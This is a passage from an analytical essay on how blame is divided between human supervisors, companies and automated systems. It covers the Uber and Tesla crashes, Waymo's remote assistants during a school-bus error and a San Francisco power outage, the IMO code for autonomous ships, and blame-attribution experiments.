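| 45 mph (Key Largo, the cruise-control limit) | 30 m | 29 m | 59 m | 3.0 s |
| 62 mph (Key Largo, actual speed) | 42 m | 56 m | 97 m | 3.5 s |

In Tempe, the alert was useless as a warning because it sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and Vasquez needed almost three seconds' warning. She had already looked up a second before impact, but that was also far too late.

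An attentive driver would not have needed it. When the car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, it was about 74 metres (243 feet) from where it hit Herzberg, and she had just entered the next lane. A driver with the reaction time and braking in the table could have stopped with about 15 metres to spare.

The NTSB reaches the same conclusion with a stricter method. It calculates that Vasquez had to start braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend, because the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop at its full braking capacity of 0.92 g. But subtracting the whole braking time assumes the car kept its original speed while braking. If we use distances instead, she had about 2.6 seconds to start braking after leaving the bend, or 4.3 seconds after the radar first detected Herzberg.

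All of this depends on how well a person could have seen Herzberg. She appears in the car's forward-facing video only about two seconds before impact, and even an attentive driver who saw no more than that could not have stopped. But investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found that people could see considerably more than the camera showed. A police officer driving the same car towards the scene could make out a similarly dressed colleague from 637 feet. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew to look for someone, so the test overstates how far away a driver would normally have seen her, but Vasquez needed less than a third of that distance to stop.

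At Key Largo, McGee would have had to start reacting about 97 metres before the Tahoe to stop in time. He was also approaching a stop sign, which gave him a reason to slow down regardless of the Tahoe. By pressing the accelerator, he added about 38 metres to his stopping distance and nearly doubled the car's kinetic energy, compared with travelling at 45 mph.

Studies of takeover times suggest that an alert would have had to come early to help. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Earlier on the trip that ended in the crash, Vasquez had taken over three seconds after an alert that the software was disengaging. If she had taken three seconds again, she would have needed an alert about 4.4 seconds before impact to stop in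 time with the braking given in the table.

The software had detected something by then but had not identified it as a hazard. Uber could have made it sound an alert for every object it failed to classify, but an operator would probably have started ignoring the alerts, much as the dairy operator had no practical way to investigate every doubtful one.

### Why watching fails

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they can't automate. The operator has to handle the hardest situations and check that the machine is working, a job people do badly. Bainbridge cites earlier vigilance research which found that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Operators who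 rarely control the process also lose the skills they need when they suddenly have to take over.

The half-hour limit does not explain Tempe, although the crash came 39 minutes after the car reached a public road. Vasquez's attention did not gradually fade during that trip. She had put her phone in the centre console before the drive began, and seemed to be looking at it before she left Uber's site.

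A slower process better explains the operator's distraction. She had completed that route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", meaning that people monitor a system less well when they have learned to trust it. It cites research in which operators were worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely failed. Improving the software can therefore make the human monitor less effective, unless the designers keep the monitor's attention.

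Ordinary drivers show a similar change. Reagan and colleagues, in *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (2021), lent 20 people cars with some automation. Those given Volvo's Pilot Assist, which combines steering and speed control, were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. The group was small, but the study compared each driver with their own earlier behaviour, so the change is harder to attribute to the type of person who likes automation.

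Some drivers also misunderstand what their cars can do. When Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2022) surveyed regular users of partial automation, 42% of the Autopilot users said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. McGee's mistaken belief that the car would avoid a collision doesn't seem to have been unusual.

None of this shows that either driver lacked a choice. Complacency may explain why Vasquez thought it was safe to look away for so long, but she still decided to have a phone playing. McGee could have left his phone on the floor until he had stopped the car. The research on vigilance is better evidence of what companies should expect from many drivers than of whether a particular driver could have behaved differently.

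### What Uber's supervisors could have seen

Uber had a camera pointed at its operators, so it could find out that they were not watching without relying on general research. The NTSB used the recording to measure where Vasquez looked. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened one lap later.

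A supervisor who watched almost any few minutes of this trip would have noticed the operator's inattention. But Uber rarely reviewed the recordings unless somebody reported a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that it had ever checked hers, though it rewarded her performance at the end of 2017. Uber had 16 supervisors for 254 operators in Tempe, so regular spot checks would not have been much work.

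The company also knew that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against phone use, then dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Because it checked so little, the number who broke the rule was probably higher.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to make notes on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. The change gave the remaining operator a reason to look away from the road, and removed a colleague who might have spotted Herzberg or told Vasquez to put the phone away. At the time, Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager.

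When testing resumed, Uber put a second person back in the car. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds. Unlike the emergency alert, the chime responds to inattention, so it can sound before the software recognises a hazard.

### A guilty plea, and no charge against Uber

The Maricopa County prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but didn't explain why. Polk sent the rest of the case back to Maricopa County and recommended that an expert analyse what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, because the video was probably misleading.

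Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, in July 2023, and that the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. The conviction was for an "undesignated" felony, which the court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

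What Vasquez had been looking at remained in dispute. Records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. Her lawyers said that the show was playing on the passenger seat while she read a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. Vasquez had told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but its records contradict this. If her lawyers were right, some of the distraction came from her employer, but she would still have been looking away from the road.

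The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was only a matter of time. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anybody to respond instantly in that situation. Porter and colleagues point out that it isn't, but Vasquez's duty was to watch continuously, which would have given her more than two seconds to begin braking. It may also be unreasonable to expect someone to watch continuously for a whole shift, but she wasn't trying to do so.

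The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. These findings do not settle who was to blame, though people sometimes cite the "probable cause" as if it did. The NTSB does not assign fault or liability, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. No court had to divide the blame between Vasquez and Uber, and the board's ranking of causes is little guide to how one would have done so.

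### A jury divides the fault

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida did have to make such a division. Tesla first asked it to end the case without a trial. In her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions*, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed some claims, including one that the car had a manufacturing defect, but let a jury decide whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers about its risks.

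*Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports two of Bloom's reasons. First, McGee admitted that he had not been driving safely, but this did not automatically make him solely responsible, especially as he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Second, the warnings might have been hard to find because they were in an owner's manual that drivers had to read on the car's touchscreen. According to Fortune (2025), Bloom also thought that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had shown "reckless disregard of human life", which allowed the plaintiffs to ask for punitive damages. The ruling left it to a jury to decide whether Tesla was liable.

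Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* says that Tesla had usually defended such cases by blaming the driver. This worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver was suing and had been drinking. In the Key Largo case, the people suing had been standing beside a parked car. McGee's mistakes could reduce Tesla's share of the blame, but the jury had no reason to blame Benavides Leon or Angulo for them.

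In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It awarded compensation for the losses and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla's motion to overturn the verdict (Tesla, 2025) gives the company's share of the compensation as $42.3 million, which puts the full losses at roughly $128 million. McGee was not a defendant, so the verdict did not order him to pay the rest.

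Tesla's 33% share of the fault applies only to the compensation. Tesla has to pay about three-quarters of the combined total of the full losses and the punitive damages, because punitive damages depend on how badly a company behaved, not on how much of the harm it caused.

The jury's percentages also measure something different from Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. If the car would have stopped with a better design, and McGee would have stopped had he been watching, then the crash depended on each of them and both have a degree of 1. A jury's shares must add up to 100%, so it has to compare how seriously each side was at fault. The causes alone don't determine that comparison, and another jury might well have chosen 50% or 20%.

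Tesla argued that McGee was the "sole cause" and that the alleged failure to warn made no difference. McGee's recklessness doesn't rule out a second cause, so for the first argument Tesla needs to show that its design played no part. The second argument seems stronger. Even if a clear message had told McGee that pressing the accelerator switched off emergency braking, he might still have reached for the phone, out of habit or because he expected an empty road. The plaintiffs needed the jury to believe that a better-informed McGee would have behaved differently, and his testimony about what he expected from Autopilot was evidence for that.

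Tesla also asked for smaller damages. It said Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would cut them to about $127 million. It wanted the full losses reduced to no more than $69 million, and argued that under the US Constitution the punitive damages should not exceed its share of the compensation. With the last two reductions, it would owe about $46 million in total. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial.

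Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. Business groups, which fear that such verdicts will discourage innovation, supported Tesla (Kang, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that such verdicts encourage companies to make safer products. On 9 November 2026, Curley reported that Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the award, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (*Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

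### Whether the drivers were moral crumple zones

Porter and colleagues take the term "moral crumple zone" from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined it for operators who are blamed for a system they have little control over. It protects the technology and the company behind it at the expense of the nearest person, unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish uses the idea to discuss accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447.

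The term fits only if the operator had little control and was blamed for something that was at least partly somebody else's fault. The Lion Air captain meets the first condition much better than Vasquez does. He was trying hard to control an aircraft whose behaviour nobody had explained to him, while she had working brakes, a clear view and enough time, and knew her job was to watch.

The second condition fits her better. Uber had switched off one braking system, limited the other, removed the second operator and hardly ever looked at its own recordings. All these decisions made a crash more likely, and the people who made them had months to reconsider. Yet Vasquez faced a homicide charge, while Uber faced no criminal charge, though it settled with Herzberg's family and had to stop testing in Arizona. Vasquez probably deserved much of the blame she received, but her guilt is a poor reason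 not to look further into Uber's.

An operator can be at fault and still shield a company from blame of its own. A distracted driver is therefore not a counterexample to the idea, though it can seem like one because people often treat the idea as a defence of the operator. Distraction can even make the shield more effective, because a video of someone looking at a phone is much easier to understand than a limit on how fast braking builds up.

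Judging by the jury's verdict, McGee was not a moral crumple zone. He had more control than Vasquez because he had chosen the speed himself, and the jury gave him most of the fault. But it also found Tesla partly at fault for the car's design and the way the company had explained it. If the appeals court accepts that McGee was the sole cause, he will have become a moral crumple zone only if the jury was right that Autopilot's design was defective, because he will then have absorbed Tesla's share of the blame.

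The idea fits a 2026 crash into a house in Texas even less well. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden the automated system with the accelerator. This gave the driver direct control of the car's speed, so it would be hard to argue that the machine was in charge of it and the driver merely took the blame. But McGee had pressed the accelerator too, and the jury still found Tesla partly responsible. The pedal's position shows who was controlling the speed, but not whether the driver pressed it on purpose or knew which protections would stop working.

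## Remote assistants for robotaxis and remote masters for ships

Vasquez and McGee each had one vehicle to watch and could reach its brakes. Waymo runs taxis in six US cities with nobody in the driver's seat. When one of its cars encounters an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to a remote assistant in Arizona, Michigan or the Philippines who had not been watching it. The assistant usually replies within seconds and then moves on to a question from another car.

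Ships are also moving toward remote operation, but a remote master has much more responsibility than a robotaxi assistant, whose duty is to answer the questions the car sends. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a code under which a ship's master can command it from an office ashore and still be responsible for everything it does.

### Driving a car from a distance and advising it

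A remote driver watches video from the car and steers, brakes and accelerates. A remote assistant answers a question or proposes a path, and the car's software decides whether and how to act on it. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compares its assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. The comparison comes from its reply to Edward Markey, a US senator who had asked seven companies how their remote operations work.

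Connection delays matter far more to a remote driver than to a remote assistant. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for the company's US centres and 250 for those abroad. If the return trip takes as long, the half-second round trip to a centre abroad would add about 10 metres to the 30 that a car at 45 mph travels while the remote driver reacts to a hazard. The same delay makes little difference to an assistant telling a stopped car which lane to use.

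Companies differ in how much remote control they allow. Aurora's trucks don't accept remote steering or braking, which Aurora says also stops outsiders from taking control. Tesla told Markey that direct remote control is a last resort. An operator can take over only when the car is stationary or nearly so, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained agents prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used it outside training.

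Tesla allows remote control because somebody may otherwise have to go to the car. This happened to Waymo during a shooting in Austin, Texas. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), a police officer got into one of its cars and, in contact with the company, took nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving and move the car to a parking garage. A remote driver might have done it sooner, but only if one was free and the connection was good.

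### What a Waymo assistant can change

Waymo's letter to Markey gives the fullest public account of its remote assistance process. The car contacts an assistant when more context would help, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed alone. The request goes to an available assistant with the right certification. Some requests are as simple as checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty, while others call for a path around an obstacle. The software keeps driving during the request, and Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers.

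Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares remote assistance to phoning a friend. The assistant can't steer or brake, and the software can reject a proposed path. In one of Waymo's examples, an assistant suggested a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. Assistants also don't watch cars that haven't requested help, so they can't step in when the software has high confidence in a wrong decision.

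Remote assistance fits neither of Baum and Laux's main roles very well. The assistant isn't a monitor, because a monitor can step in without being asked. An assistant is close to an approver if the car waits for the answer, but has no influence if the software resolves the question first. The assistant's influence can therefore vary from one car to the next, and the assistant may not know whether an answer had any effect.

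At some companies, the assistant's role is closer to formal approval. May Mobility's assistants approve manoeuvres that would take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. Motional's cars stop and send the assistant a description of the situation and a proposed plan, which the assistant can accept or replace. In both cases the software makes a final check before the vehicle moves.

None of these arrangements is meant to prevent a sudden collision. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a student pedestrian, causing minor injuries. The remote agent could affect only the aftermath. The NTSB reports that the agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. Waymo has a specialised US team that handles such events, deals with police and arranges towing.

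### A wrong answer about a school bus

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of how an empty Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. The bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to wait.

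The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It queried remote assistance about whether the bus was a school bus with active signals, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved off. Nobody was hurt.

If the agent had said "Yes", the car would presumably have stayed where it was, so the answer was probably necessary for the violation. The agent's degree of responsibility is 1 by Chockler and Halpern's measure. The agent also seems to have had enough time, since the car was standing still. We can't judge how far the agent was at fault without knowing what the agent could see, which the NTSB's account doesn't describe. The board has not yet determined a probable cause.

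Waymo presents the software's ability to reject advice as a safeguard. It is a good one when the assistant proposes a path, because the sensors can detect a cyclist in the way even if the assistant has missed it. But when the assistant supplies a fact, the software may have no better evidence to check it against. If the software was uncertain enough about the bus to stop and request help, it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

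Waymo could have prevented this mistake by requiring a second opinion before any car passed a possible school bus, or by having the car wait until the bus moved. Either rule would cause some delay, but wrongly waiting behind an ordinary bus is a much smaller error than wrongly passing a school bus. The company already knew that its cars had a problem with school buses. A month earlier, after a federal investigation into similar incidents, it had notified the regulator of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles.

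Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has called for federal oversight of remote assistants and is particularly worried about those who work overseas. The agent in the Austin error was in the United States, so distance isn't an obvious explanation for it. One case can't show whether agents abroad make more or fewer mistakes.

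### Eighty-four seconds an hour

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one assistant for every 43 cars. If the assistants divided their time equally, each car would get about 84 seconds of one person's attention per hour, whereas Vasquez could give her car the whole hour.

Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week. Waymo's cars make about 400,000 paid trips and drive about 4 million miles a week, so about 106 seconds of assistance are available for each trip, or 11 seconds for each mile.

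These are rough averages. Some cars are parked or charging, which leaves more time for the others. But the 70 include the special team for collisions and police, and agents can answer only the kinds of request they are certified for. Waymo keeps its actual operator-to-vehicle ratios confidential, so we can't tell how many suitable agents a particular city has at a busy hour.

Still, 84 seconds could be plenty if cars seldom request help and their requests don't all come at once. If each answer takes an agent 20 seconds, seventy agents can handle 210 requests a minute, enough for every car in the fleet to send about four an hour. A request about a delivery van in Phoenix is unrelated to one about roadworks in Los Angeles, so such requests will usually arrive at different times.

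This pattern breaks when a shared cause makes many cars ask for help at once. If 1,000 cars ask at the same moment, the agents answer 70 of them in the first 20 seconds, and the last car waits five minutes. Agents can't save up attention during quiet hours for such a surge. They also can't divide their attention among all the waiting cars, because two seconds is not enough to understand a junction. The cars at the back of the queue have no agent while they wait, even though the average for the day has hardly changed.

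### The San Francisco power cut

This happened on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a junction where everybody stops and takes turns, but it sometimes asks an assistant to confirm that the car may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests for confirmation spiked. The backlog delayed answers, and some waiting cars added to the congestion.

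The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stoppages, based on data that Waymo submitted to the state regulator. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, adds that each lasted at least two minutes. The county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), refers instead to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the number of cars may have been smaller because a car can stop more than once.

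People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. SFCTA also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff had trouble reaching the company. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers made 31 calls to its hotline for emergency services, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo told the city that the surge in assistance requests had slowed the hotline too.

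The trouble that evening came from late answers. As far as we know, no assistant gave a wrong one. Assistants had the authority to help a car waiting in the queue, but they had no information about it and no time for it until its turn came, so it makes little sense to look for the individual who failed to release the car blocking the ambulance.

The engineer Philip Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He seems right about the staffing, but the two causes overlap, because someone at Waymo had decided when the software should generate questions. Waymo says it adopted these confirmations out of caution in its early days and had found that they worked in smaller outages. The rule suited a small fleet but became a hazard as the fleet grew, even though each car was still following it correctly.

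Stopping is also less reliably safe for a fleet than for a single car. Aurora tells Markey that if nobody answers one of its trucks, the truck can pull safely off the freeway. A robotaxi at a dark junction, however, may have nowhere to go. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford CIS, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis during the outage. Assistants may need to release such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if a different person handles each request separately.

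Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars send fewer requests to remote assistants. It updated the software to give the cars information about regional power outages, so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. The change seems sensible here because the correct rule is known in advance and an assistant adds little by confirming it. Reducing requests would be harder to defend for unfamiliar scenes that the software often misreads.

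Zoox, another robotaxi company, says that it tracks how busy its assistants are and, to prevent a backlog, can call in more of them, pass sessions to another centre or reduce the number of cars available. Taking cars off the road early costs money, but it is the only one of these measures that works even if the company has no more staff to call in.

### The code for autonomous ships

The IMO's International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code) took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not yet mandatory. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026). Under the timetable in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), governments will first try out the code, then adopt a binding version by July 2030 that enters into force on 1 January 2032. Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever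 MASS Code* (2026) reports that the IMO's safety committee kept the 2032 date despite a suggestion that 2036 might be more realistic.

A February 2026 draft of the MASS Code defines a "mode of operation" by whether a function is remotely operated or autonomous, and whether there are people on board. It has no ranked levels like those of the SAE scale. A ship's navigation could be in one mode while a crew on board handles other functions. The draft appears with proposed corrections in *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026) by IACS, an association of the bodies that inspect and classify ships.

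According to Infomarine, the adopted code adds a rule that the master should be on board if any crew or other persons are. The table combines this rule with the draft's modes.

| Mode | What controls the function | Where the master should be |
|---|---|---|
| Remote, with people on board | An operator outside the ship | On board |
| Remote, with nobody on board | An operator outside the ship | May be ashore |
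| Autonomous, with people on board | The ship's own system | On board |
| Autonomous, with nobody on board | The ship's own system | May be ashore |

In the first row, oddly, the master may be on the ship while somebody on land steers it. The master keeps overall responsibility in all four rows.

Remote operators work from a remote operations centre, which the draft defines as any place away from the ship where people can operate some or all of its functions. Unlike Waymo's rules, the draft allows for remote driving. It defines "direct control" as continuous operation of a function in real time, and "override" as taking over a function from an autonomous system or a remote operator.

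The draft requires a centre to hold a certificate and a minimum safe staffing document for each ship it operates. A centre with several ships also needs a joint plan for watchkeeping and other tasks, approved by every national authority that issued one of the staffing documents. Without this plan, the same officer could count towards the minimum for several ships. The draft also says that adding a second ship to a centre approved to control one may require a review of the assumptions behind that approval.

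### Whether a master ashore can intervene

A ship's master has always been responsible for the ship, even when someone else steers it. While the master sleeps, officers keep watch, with orders to call the master if something worries them. In principle, a master could therefore remain responsible while working ashore, provided that a person or system reliably calls when needed, the master can understand the situation, and the ship carries out the master's orders.

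Ships often give a remote operator more time to assess a situation and act than cars do. Two ships that are six nautical miles apart and closing at 30 knots will meet in twelve minutes. A quarter-second connection delay doesn't matter over that period, and a master ashore could study the radar picture, talk to the other ship and still order a turn. But the alarm has to come early because a heavy ship responds slowly. If the master learns of the problem with one minute left, there may be no order that would prevent a collision.

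A bigger problem is that a master ashore has only the information that sensors and cameras transmit. A master on board can also look out of the window, feel an unusual vibration or send an engineer to investigate a smell of smoke. When the ship has no crew on board, the remote master has no one to send and is in much the same position as the surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an overlay.

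The connection may fail completely. The draft handles this kind of problem with "fallback states", which the ship enters when it can't stay within its approved limits. A master who loses contact still has the duty but can no longer give an order, like the depot monitor whose stop button had no radio link to the truck. The ship's behaviour then depends on the fallback state that people chose before the voyage. It would be unfair to blame the master for failing to send a command that could not arrive, but it may be fair to hold the master responsible for sailing with a poor fallback plan if they had a real say in it.

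Several ships could also need help at once, since a storm or a failed satellite link might affect every ship that a centre operates, just as the power cut affected Waymo's cars. The draft rightly requires staffing decisions to consider fallback states and emergencies as well as normal operation. Average workload is a poor guide to how many staff a centre needs when several ships have emergencies at the same time.

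The master's legal position therefore doesn't guarantee an ability to intervene. According to gCaptain, the code requires more than naming a master. The additional requirements will depend heavily on how national authorities apply the code. They may use existing international training standards for seafarers to decide what staff in an operations centre must know. Strict authorities could give a master ashore about as much control as many masters have from their cabins, while a lax authority could leave the master responsible for four ships with no practical way to help any of them.

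### Decisions made before the machine asks

The Austin agent's "No" caused one car to pass one bus. Waymo's new rule for dark traffic lights changed how thousands of cars would behave at every such junction in the next outage. The people who wrote that rule probably had more influence over the traffic than any assistant on duty.

Software releases can shift the work in similar ways. Motional says that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, and that this share fell to about 6% after it improved the cars' ability to change lanes and avoid objects. The drop shows that engineers had taken over most of one kind of decision, but not whether assistants received fewer requests in total. Any mistake the engineers made would be repeated wherever the same situation arose.

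For ships, much of the influence comes from the approval process. The draft bases approval on a document that describes how the ship will operate, and if those plans change, the company must repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. Whoever approves a route through a busy strait, or accepts a certain quality of connection there, helps decide what problems the master will face and what means the master will have to handle them. If the same people also revise the limits as they learn how the ship behaves, this is anticipatory monitoring in Baum and Laux's sense.

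Companies need to plan staffing together with the rules for when cars request help. In the example of 1,000 simultaneous questions, Waymo would need 1,000 suitable assistants on duty to answer them all within 20 seconds, and most would have nothing to do on a normal day. If the software could safely resolve nine out of ten of those questions, the existing 70 assistants could answer the rest in 40 seconds. But if the software resolved them wrongly, adding assistants would not help, because the cars would no longer send them those questions.

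These earlier decisions are harder for outsiders to examine than an assistant's answer. Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a car, so investigators could establish what the agent in Novi replied and when. But at the San Francisco hearing, the company declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. A regulator could require these figures before licensing the service. Senator Markey's office argues that a car with no safety driver needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a human backup. The number of people available to answer when demand is high seems a good place to start.

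## Experiments on whom people blame when a human and a machine share a task

Most people who judge an operator know much less about what the operator did than accident investigators, who can often check logs and recordings. Managers and newspaper readers usually go by a short summary, and jurors depend on what the two sides present. To study how people judge with such limited information, psychologists use vignettes, which are short invented stories about an accident. They give different groups different versions, for example by changing whether the driver was paying attention, and ask how responsible each party was.

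In these experiments, people mostly still blame the human even when a machine does most of the work, as long as the human has a duty to watch it. The responsibility people assign to the human falls with automation in some studies and rises in others, partly because the researchers compared different things.

### A crash after a sudden request to take over

For *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recruited 250 licensed drivers online and gave each of them one of five versions of a story. In the story, a partially automated car has been driving without trouble for a long time while its driver, Robyn, supervises. The car then encounters a situation it can't handle and signals Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn fails to do so, and the car crashes.

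The versions differ only in what Robyn was doing beforehand. Participants used 100-point scales to rate how aware Robyn would be of the situation and whether Robyn could take control successfully. We can work out the average ratings from the statistical model coefficients that Beckers and colleagues publish.

| What Robyn was doing | Judged awareness | Judged ability to take over |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the car and the road | 81 | 75 |
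| Choosing a podcast, or wondering what to have for dinner | 38 | 45 |
| Reading news articles, or daydreaming about a holiday | 31 | 37 |

Participants therefore understood that a distracted driver is less able to step in. They then rated how responsible Robyn, the car and its manufacturer each were for the accident. By the model's estimates, they rated an attentive Robyn around 70 out of 100 and a distracted Robyn around 85. They rated the car about 65 points lower than Robyn, and the manufacturer about 56 points lower.

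Participants' judgments of Robyn's ability to intervene made almost no difference to these responsibility ratings. If two participants read about the same degree of distraction, and one rated Robyn's ability ten points lower than the other, the model predicts that their ratings of Robyn's responsibility would differ by less than one point. Even at the edge of the 99% confidence interval, the difference is only 2.3 points. Participants who thought Robyn less able to intervene didn't shift responsibility to the car or the manufacturer either. Whether Robyn had chosen to do something else or had drifted off also made no detectable difference.

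### Whether the participants were being unreasonable

The paper's full title describes these as crashes that drivers "cannot reasonably avoid." Beckers and colleagues argue that a person's responsibility should not exceed their ability to control the outcome, and that the ratings reveal a "culpability gap" between responsibility and control. Their argument is close to Porter and colleagues' condition that a person must have been able to act otherwise. But the ratings are more reasonable than the title suggests.

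The participants didn't agree that the crash was unavoidable. The vignettes don't specify how many seconds Robyn had, and people who read about the attentive driver rated Robyn's ability at 75. If they thought Robyn could probably have prevented the crash, a responsibility rating of about 70 matches the researchers' own standard.

When Robyn was distracted by a news article, the inability to take over was partly Robyn's own doing. Robyn could have put the article away, and it seems fair to judge a driver on that earlier choice, as prosecutors did with Rafaela Vasquez. Blame is harder to defend in the versions where Robyn daydreams, because nobody decides to let their mind wander, and long stretches of uneventful supervision make it more likely. Beckers and colleagues have a much stronger case in those versions that people expect too much of drivers.

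The question was also ambiguous. Beckers and colleagues asked to what extent each party was "responsible for the accident", and deliberately left room for legal, causal, moral and role responsibility. Someone who understood this as a question about roles could give Robyn 90 points without considering reaction times, since taking over was Robyn's job. Many of the written explanations fit this reading. Participants wrote that the driver was supposed to supervise, had chosen to use such a car, and should have known what the manual required. The few who mentioned that people are easily distracted or slow to react held Robyn less responsible.

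The experiment has no version in which Robyn watches the road the whole time and gets half a second's warning. Such a version would separate inability from fault, which occur together in all the distracted versions, and would resemble the Lion Air captain's situation more than Vasquez's. Participants may also have known little about the job they were judging. Of the 250, 201 never or rarely drove a partially automated car, and the researchers didn't tell them how badly people perform when they supervise for long periods. Beckers and colleagues leave open whether that information would have changed the ratings.

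### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

Awad, Levine and six colleagues (2020) separated human errors from machine errors in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. In their vignettes, a car has a main driver and a second driver who monitors the main driver and can override it. Either driver can be a human or a machine. In one story, the main driver is on a safe course and the second driver swerves into a pedestrian. In another, the main driver is heading for a pedestrian and the second driver does nothing.

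In the swerving story only one party errs, and participants blamed that party whether it was a person or a machine. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports average blame of 84 out of 100 for the machine when it swerved and 87 for the human when the human swerved. The party that had kept to the safe course averaged less than 20 in both cases.

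The table gives average ratings from a study of 779 people for the story in which nobody avoids the pedestrian. Each figure combines ratings of blame and causal responsibility, and the machine's score combines ratings of the car and its manufacturer.

| Who controls the car | Person in the car | Car or company |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 76 | 36 |
| Human drives, machine can override | 73 | 49 |
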